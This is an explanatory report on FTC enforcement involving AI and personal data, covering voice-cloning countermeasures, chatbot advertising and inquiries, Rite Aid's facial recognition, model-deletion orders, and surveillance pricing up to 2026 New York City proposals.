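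The FTC still pursues fake reviews in other ways. In August 2024, all five commissioners approved a trade regulation rule against creating, buying or selling them, including reviews written by AI. Ferguson and Holyoak therefore agreed that fake reviews were illegal, but disagreed with the majority about whether to blame the toolmaker. In the same week it dropped the Rytr order, the FTC warned companies about possible violations of this rule, as Mondaq reported.

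### Voice cloning

Voice-cloning software can imitate a person from a short recording. A scammer can take the recording from social media and call a grandparent, posing as a grandchild who urgently needs money. But the software can also restore the voice of someone who has lost it through illness, so the FTC would struggle to allege that it has no legitimate use.

In November 2023 the FTC announced a Voice Cloning Challenge, with a top prize of $25,000 for ideas to protect the public. It added that if no workable ideas emerged, policymakers should consider stricter limits on the technology. In April 2024 it named four winners:

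- AI Detect, from the small company OmniSpeech, uses machine learning to tell synthetic speech from human speech.
- Pindrop, a call-security company, checks calls as they happen, in two-second chunks. Like AI Detect, it may miss clones made with a new tool, and a false alarm could lead someone to hang up on a real relative.
- DeFake, by Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, adds slight distortions to a recording before the speaker publishes it, so that software makes a poor copy. It cannot protect recordings that are already online.
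- OriginStory, from a team at Arizona State University, uses sensors in the microphone to confirm that a living person is speaking, and marks the recording as human. Until most devices have those sensors, the lack of a mark will prove nothing.

All four put the work on speakers, listeners and device makers. None would stop a cloning company from serving a scammer.

The FTC's existing telemarketing rule covers part of the problem. It forbids most sales calls that play a recorded message, unless the person has agreed in writing to receive them. In March 2024 the agency confirmed that this includes calls made with cloned voices. The rule also forbids giving substantial help to a telemarketer while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking the rule's main provisions. But it applies to sales and charity calls, so it may not cover a scammer who pretends to be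 someone's grandchild and asks for bail money.

The impersonation rule leaves a similar gap because it forbids posing as a government body or a business, but not as a private person. To close this gap, FTC commissioners proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals when they adopted it 3–0 in February 2024. The original rule took effect on April 1. The proposal would also cover anyone who supplies goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that a customer will use them for illegal impersonation, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Issues Supplemental Rulemaking to Combat Impersonation Fraud* (2024). This could reach AI platforms, though ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* found it hard to predict how the FTC would judge what a company had reason to know.

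Ferguson used this history effectively in his Rytr dissent. The Commission's 2022 draft of the impersonation rule would have made suppliers liable without proof of knowledge. Commenters objected that this would punish unwitting companies, so the Commission removed the provision and added a knowledge requirement to the new proposal. Seven months later, it charged Rytr without alleging knowledge. The Commission did not explain the difference when it replied to critics of the case.

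The Commission does not appear to have adopted the 2024 proposal. In September 2026 it opened a new inquiry into whether to change the impersonation rule because of online platforms' role in promoting scams, and it took comments until November 30 (FTC, 2026). According to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the agency wrote that these scams have spread further through search engines, social media and online marketplaces, which earn money by optimizing ads even when the advertiser is a fraud.

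Mufarrige also told WSB-TV that tech platforms were not "doing enough" about scams. This is a little surprising, because he defended the Rytr reversal by objecting to FTC action against technology that "potentially could be used in a problematic manner." The cases differ because platforms deliver real scam ads and earn money from them, but in both, the FTC was asking a company to take some responsibility for what its customers do.

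The FTC does not appear to have sued any company for supplying voice-cloning software. To sue one after the Rytr reversal, it would probably need evidence that the company knew, or had reason to know, that particular customers were scammers.

### Chatbots

A chatbot can also mislead its own user, with no scammer involved. Michael Atleson, an FTC staff attorney, wrote in a May 2023 blog post, "The Luring Test: AI and the engineering of consumer trust," that people tend to trust a machine that seems neutral and talks like a person. A company could exploit that trust to steer them into harmful decisions about their money, health or work. He advised companies to make ads in a chatbot's answers easy to recognize and to tell users when a commercial relationship is behind a recommendation.

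Hidden advertising is a familiar kind of deception, but it is much harder to say when a chatbot's friendly manner becomes manipulation. Atleson's post could not settle that question because staff guidance is not binding. The post also dates from a four-year period whose business guidance the FTC took down in March 2025.

In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page demand for information that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The agency asked how the company handled false or disparaging statements that its models made about real people. It also asked about a bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The data questions were standard for the FTC, but the questions about false statements were less usual. A chatbot's false statement about someone can damage that person's reputation without misleading anyone about a purchase, so the FTC might have had to argue that the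 practice was unfair rather than deceptive. The agency has announced no case against OpenAI from the inquiry and does not appear to have said publicly that it closed it.

On January 16, 2025, in Khan's last days as chair, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department over alleged risks and harms to young users from My AI, the chatbot in its Snapchat app. The Commission acknowledged that it does not usually publicize referrals. Ferguson, who had not taken part in the vote, issued a dissent arguing that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The Commission did not release the complaint, so outsiders could not judge the evidence or his objection. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued.

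Ferguson continued to address chatbots and children after he became chair. In September 2025 the FTC ordered OpenAI, Snap and five other companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the harm to young users. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

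## Facial recognition, personal data and surveillance pricing

Two days after warning advertisers about self-regulation, Levine gave a blunter speech to the Consumer Data Industry Association, whose members include credit bureaus and background-check firms. In *Surveillance in the Shadows* (2023), he said that unchecked trade in personal data endangered Americans' privacy, finances and liberty. The limits he wanted on companies' use of data depended on the ban on unfair practices, which his critics considered the FTC's weakest legal basis.

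### Why Levine gave up on notice and choice

Levine argued that people don't have time to read hundreds of pages of privacy policies, and that those who do can rarely refuse the terms because so much of daily life depends on online services. People have even less protection from data brokers, whom most never deal with directly. He conceded that some notice and choice, "however illusory," was better than none.

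Levine also explained why companies collect more data than they need. An app may need a phone's location to find the nearest gas station, but it can also sell a record of everywhere the phone goes. Brokers combine such records into profiles and resell them, with little reason to check their accuracy or ask what buyers will do with them. He called this "data maximization" and cited an estimate that the market was worth $240 billion in 2021.

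He named three harms:

- **Privacy.** An organization used phone location data to identify a Catholic priest who had visited places associated with gay people, and forced him to resign.
- **Access to economic life.** Landlords, lenders and employers rely on profiles that may be wrong. The FTC had accused AppFolio, a tenant-screening company, of failing to ensure that criminal and eviction records were accurate.
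- **Civil liberties.** Brokers sell lists of people by religion, and a California county reportedly hired one to track church attendance during the COVID lockdown. Government agencies can buy location data that they might otherwise need a warrant to get.

The privacy example best supports Levine's case for new limits. Credit-reporting law already requires accuracy in tenant screening, and the FTC cannot stop the government from buying data, which is why Levine pointed to bills in Congress.

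The FTC had begun to impose such limits through settlements. Its orders against the health companies GoodRx, BetterHelp and Premom banned them from sharing sensitive health data for advertising, even with consent. The Record's *FTC official attacks data brokers at industry conference* noted that a federal judge had dismissed the FTC's suit against Kochava, a location-data broker, that May. The FTC amended its complaint, and the judge let the case proceed in February 2024.

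### Personal data as training material

AI gives companies another reason to keep data, because they can use customers' messages, photos and recordings to train models. Many companies collected that material under policies that never mentioned AI.

In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies against quietly rewriting their terms so they could use customers' data. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes the staff's objection to telling customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment." The staff relied on a case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics. The company had changed its privacy policy, without telling customers or getting their consent, so that it could share data it had already collected.

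VentureBeat complained that the warning came late, pointing to a change Google made in July 2023. A bigger limitation is that the warning depends on notice. It protects people who gave their data under an old promise, but a company can write broad AI rights into its terms from the start, and new customers will click "agree" without reading them.

### The biometric policy statement

In May 2023 the Commission set out how it would apply Section 5 to biometric information, meaning data about a person's face, voice, fingerprints or other physical or behavioral traits. The FTC (2023) listed six things it would consider in deciding whether a company's use was unfair:

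- whether the company assessed foreseeable harms before collecting the data
- whether it dealt promptly with known or foreseeable risks
- whether it collected or used the data secretly or unexpectedly
- whether it checked vendors and others who would have access
- whether it trained its staff
- whether it kept monitoring the technology

This made the unfairness test more concrete, since the FTC could now fault a company for careless deployment alone. WilmerHale (2023), a law firm, saw the statement as another sign of the FTC's "expansive view" of unfairness and warned that companies without risk assessments would struggle to defend themselves. The 3–0 vote is little evidence of bipartisan agreement, because the Commission had no Republican members at the time.

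### Rite Aid's watchlist

Seven months later the FTC used the same approach against the drugstore chain Rite Aid. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) presents the case as a guide to what could happen to companies that ignore the policy statement.

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores, most of them in large cities, without telling customers. According to the FTC, employees uploaded pictures to a watchlist of people they believed had committed or attempted crimes in a store. Many of the pictures were blurry stills from security cameras or photos taken on phones. Rite Aid told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible," and the watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people.

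Cameras compared shoppers' faces with the watchlist. If the software found a match, employees got an alert on their phones, usually with the instruction "Approach and Identify." They were supposed to ask the person to leave and call the police if the person refused.

A large watchlist makes false matches more likely, and so do poor photos. Suppose software wrongly matches two different faces once in ten million comparisons. With 20,000 faces on the list, about one innocent shopper in 500 would set off an alert, and doubling the list would roughly double the number of false alarms.

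The failures of Rite Aid's facial recognition system were obvious without a statistical test. In one five-day period, the system produced over 900 alerts for a single picture, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another picture, uploaded in the Bronx in May 2020, set off over 1,000 alerts in the following months, 99 percent of them in or around Los Angeles. It accounted for nearly 5 percent of the company's alerts in that period.

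Employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their families, and told them to leave without their medicine. The FTC alleged that women and Black, Asian and Latino shoppers were especially likely to be treated this way. It also said false matches were more likely in stores in neighborhoods where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in those where white people were.

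The safeguards Rite Aid lacked closely matched those in the policy statement. Rite Aid had not considered the risk of misidentifying people, or asked either of its vendors whether they had tested the software's accuracy. The first vendor's contract expressly disclaimed any responsibility for false identifications. Rite Aid ignored its own standards for image quality, barely mentioned false matches in staff training, and did not track how often they happened. Its later system had a way to report a "bad match," which Rite Aid required employees to use, but the company never made sure that they did.

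This is the strongest unfairness case in Levine's AI record because the injuries were concrete, the surveillance was secret, and matching a Bronx suspect with a shopper in Los Angeles does little to prevent theft. The FTC could also treat the unequal error rates as part of the injury, whereas it later needed an advertising claim to address bias in its case against IntelliVision.

Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. HIPAA Journal reports a 45-day deadline for deleting the images. Before using any automated biometric security system, Rite Aid would need good evidence that the system was accurate. It would have to post notices, tell people in writing when it put them on a watchlist or acted against them, and investigate their complaints. If errors threatened to harm customers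 and the company could not control the risk, it would have to shut the system down.

Those conditions are more useful to other retailers than the ban because they describe a system the FTC might accept. But no court ruled on whether Section 5 requires them, which again raises Holyoak's objection to making law by settlement. Rite Aid had little reason to fight the case because it was in bankruptcy, had stopped using the technology three years earlier, and was also accused of violating a 2010 data security order. It told The Record it was "pleased to reach an agreement," though it disputed the facial recognition allegations and called the program a limited pilot. The chain closed its last stores in October 2025, so the order now has almost no practical effect.

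### Deleting the model as well as the data

Algorithmic disgorgement means making a company delete models as well as data. The rationale is that a company allowed to keep a model it trained on data it had no right to use would keep most of what it gained. According to the law firm Mintz, the FTC first ordered this in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users.

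One example of the remedy is the order against Everalbum, which became final in May 2021, just before Levine took over the Bureau. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, told users it would not apply facial recognition unless they turned it on, but switched it on automatically for most of them. The FTC also alleged that the company kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them.

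The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required three deletions:

1. Within 30 days, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
2. Within 90 days, it had to delete the "face embeddings" of users who had not expressly agreed to them. An embedding is a list of numbers that software computes from a face so that it can compare one face with another.
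3. Also within 90 days, it had to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users.

After each step, the company had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records and interview employees.

The World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* describes how the advocacy group got the FTC to agree to release Everalbum's later compliance report. By then the company had renamed itself Paravision and was selling facial recognition to businesses and governments. Paravision reported that its current software used none of the Ever data and ranked among the best in the world. Its only comment on the deletions was that it had submitted the required statements on time.

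The company may well have done everything the FTC asked, but an outsider cannot confirm this from that report, and inspecting the new software might not confirm it either. A trained model normally has no separate entry for each photo. Training on a photo slightly adjusts many of the model's internal numbers, and training on other photos adjusts those numbers too. Researchers can test whether a model responds to a particular image as if it had been trained on it, but the results are usually probabilistic. A company could also use a forbidden model to label new images, then train another model on those labels. The best evidence would be complete records of what went into each model, but a dishonest company would have good reason not to keep them.

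Deleting a model can still force a company to pay for retraining, and the threat of losing a valuable model is a better deterrent than an order to delete old photos. The remedy works best for a specialized model built mainly from one improper source. It would be much harder to justify destroying a general chatbot trained on a huge mixture of text over a small share of its data, because the remedy would be out of proportion to the violation.

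The FTC did not always show that a model existed when it required a company to destroy one. In March 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled allegations that they had collected children's data through a weight-loss app without parental permission. They paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) that the FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained any algorithms on the data. The provision may have been a harmless precaution, but it could hardly deprive the companies of a gain that nobody had identified.

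### Children's voices and Alexa

The May 2023 case against Amazon involved a clearer use of data for AI. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, recorded children's requests, and the company kept the recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them. Amazon argued that the recordings helped improve its speech recognition. They were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults.

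The FTC accused Amazon of keeping voice and location data for years and preventing parents from exercising their right to delete it. Even when parents got recordings deleted, Amazon sometimes kept written transcripts. This violated the federal rule on children's online privacy, which gives parents control over the data and limits how long a company may keep it. The FTC could therefore enforce specific legal duties instead of relying on Section 5 alone.

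Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings, and stop using data covered by deletion requests to create or improve its products. The order was milder than Everalbum's in that it did not require Amazon to destroy speech models already trained partly on those recordings. But it usefully established for parents that wanting to improve an algorithm does not entitle a company to keep a child's data forever.

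### The rule that never came

In August 2022, the Commission voted 3–2 to begin work on a trade regulation rule about commercial surveillance and data security. The rule could have covered whole industries, while settlements bind one company at a time. The Commission asked the public 95 questions, including how to address errors and discrimination by automated systems. The two Republican commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, objected. Phillips thought the FTC was trying to act as a legislature, and Wilson feared that the effort would undermine a bipartisan privacy bill in Congress.

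The FTC received more than 11,000 comments but never proposed the text of a rule. Even supporters of the rulemaking doubted how much it could do. In September 2023 Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democrat, told Congress that the FTC was best placed to act against data brokers through individual cases, while lawmakers could make sweeping changes, The Record reported. The privacy bill also failed, and the Commission under Ferguson did not replace the surveillance proposal, so Levine never got the general limits he wanted.

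The FTC could still investigate, and in September 2024 its staff published a report on nine social media and video companies, including Meta, YouTube and TikTok. They found that the companies collected data on users and nonusers, sometimes from brokers, and fed it into automated systems that people had little power to opt out of. All five commissioners voted to release the report, but two dissented from parts of it. Ferguson objected to its treatment of targeted advertising and AI, and Holyoak worried that its recommendations could restrict online speech. The FTC had demanded the information nearly four years earlier, in December 2020, before the boom in generative AI.

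### What the pricing study found

In July 2024 the Commission unanimously ordered eight companies to provide information about surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices or offers. The companies supply pricing tools and advice to retailers. Staff based their early findings, released in January 2025, on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, PROS, Bloomreach and Revionics.

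The six companies had at least 250 clients, including grocery and clothing stores. The FTC (2025) described tools that recommend prices, sort shoppers into groups, or decide which products appear first in a search. These tools can use location, past purchases, items left in a cart and mouse movements. For example, a store could infer that a shopper who chooses fast delivery for baby formula is a rushed parent who cares less about price, and show that person more expensive thermometers first.

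That example and the others in the findings were hypothetical, which the staff said protected trade secrets. But this left readers unable to tell how often retailers used the tools to charge two people different prices for the same thing. Showing someone a more expensive thermometer is different from charging them more for the same one, and some tools only adjusted prices by store. Several of the companies denied that their products set individual prices.

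Khan went further than the evidence when she announced the results. The FTC quoted her as saying that retailers "frequently" used personal information to set tailored prices, while the staff mostly described what the tools could do. Some suppliers claimed to raise clients' profit margins by 1 to 4 percent, but higher margins can come from lower costs as well as higher prices. The staff reached no conclusion about whether anyone had broken the law.

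The FTC voted 3–2 to release the findings. Ferguson, joined by Holyoak, accused the majority of rushing out "early impressions" for a press release before President Trump took office. He argued that companies would be less willing to cooperate if the FTC published damaging information before they had finished responding. BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) also criticized the reliance on hypothetical cases.

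Ferguson was right that the findings were thin, but he had voted for the study and said the public would value the completed version. Less than a week after the FTC asked for public comments, he had become chair and closed the comment period, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025). The FTC does not appear to have published a final report since, so the agency best able to compel the evidence has not answered the most important question, which is whether shoppers pay more.

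### From federal studies to New York City

Levine kept working on pricing after leaving the FTC. In 2025 he and Stephanie Nguyen, the agency's former chief technologist, published a report on loyalty programs. They argued that companies attract shoppers with discounts, study their behavior and then use what they learn to raise prices. Levine also testified before the US Senate.

In *Remarks as Prepared*, an April 2026 speech at Berkeley, Levine compared surveillance pricing to the secret rates that railroads once offered favored customers. Congress banned those rates in 1887 and made railroads publish their prices. He wanted similarly clear rules now, and rejected the idea that shoppers should need AI assistants to bargain with sellers' algorithms.

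The comparison is useful but incomplete. Farmers often had only one railroad, while many shoppers can choose another store. Publishing rates was also a form of disclosure, which Levine now considers an inadequate remedy. His better example is New York City's minimum pay for app delivery workers, now more than $22 an hour. An app can use any algorithm to assign trips, and the city only has to check whether the worker was paid enough. In a typical unfairness case, the FTC would have to prove how the algorithm reached its decision.

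The city had recently recovered nearly $5 million from Uber and two other delivery apps for underpaying workers. It also made Uber offer to reinstate workers whom its algorithm had deactivated for canceling too many trips. A new city law requires apps to have a good reason for removing workers and lets workers appeal to human reviewers. These labor protections incidentally limit automated management. Much of Levine's other work has no particular connection to AI. For example, DCWP's *Mamdani Administration Announces Landmark Consumer Protection Rules to Ban Subscription Traps* (2026) describes rules on hidden fees and subscription cancellations.

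Levine's old and new jobs overlap most directly on surveillance pricing. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (June 2026), he supported a City Council bill to ban the practice. He asked the Council to let consumers sue and to stop companies from using data collected for discounts to raise other people's prices. He also backed a separate bill that would limit grocery stores to one price increase per item every 24 hours, even when all shoppers pay the same price.

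Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Amazon and Instacart, warned that companies facing lawsuits from individual shoppers might drop their loyalty programs and discounts. NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing* reported the objection and noted that neither bill had come to a vote. The risk is real because a discount for one customer can look like a higher price for everyone else. Levine's proposed limit on reusing discount data would address part of this risk, but the Council would still have to define which personalized discounts are legal. New York State has so far taken a milder approach, requiring companies since November 2025 to disclose when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price.
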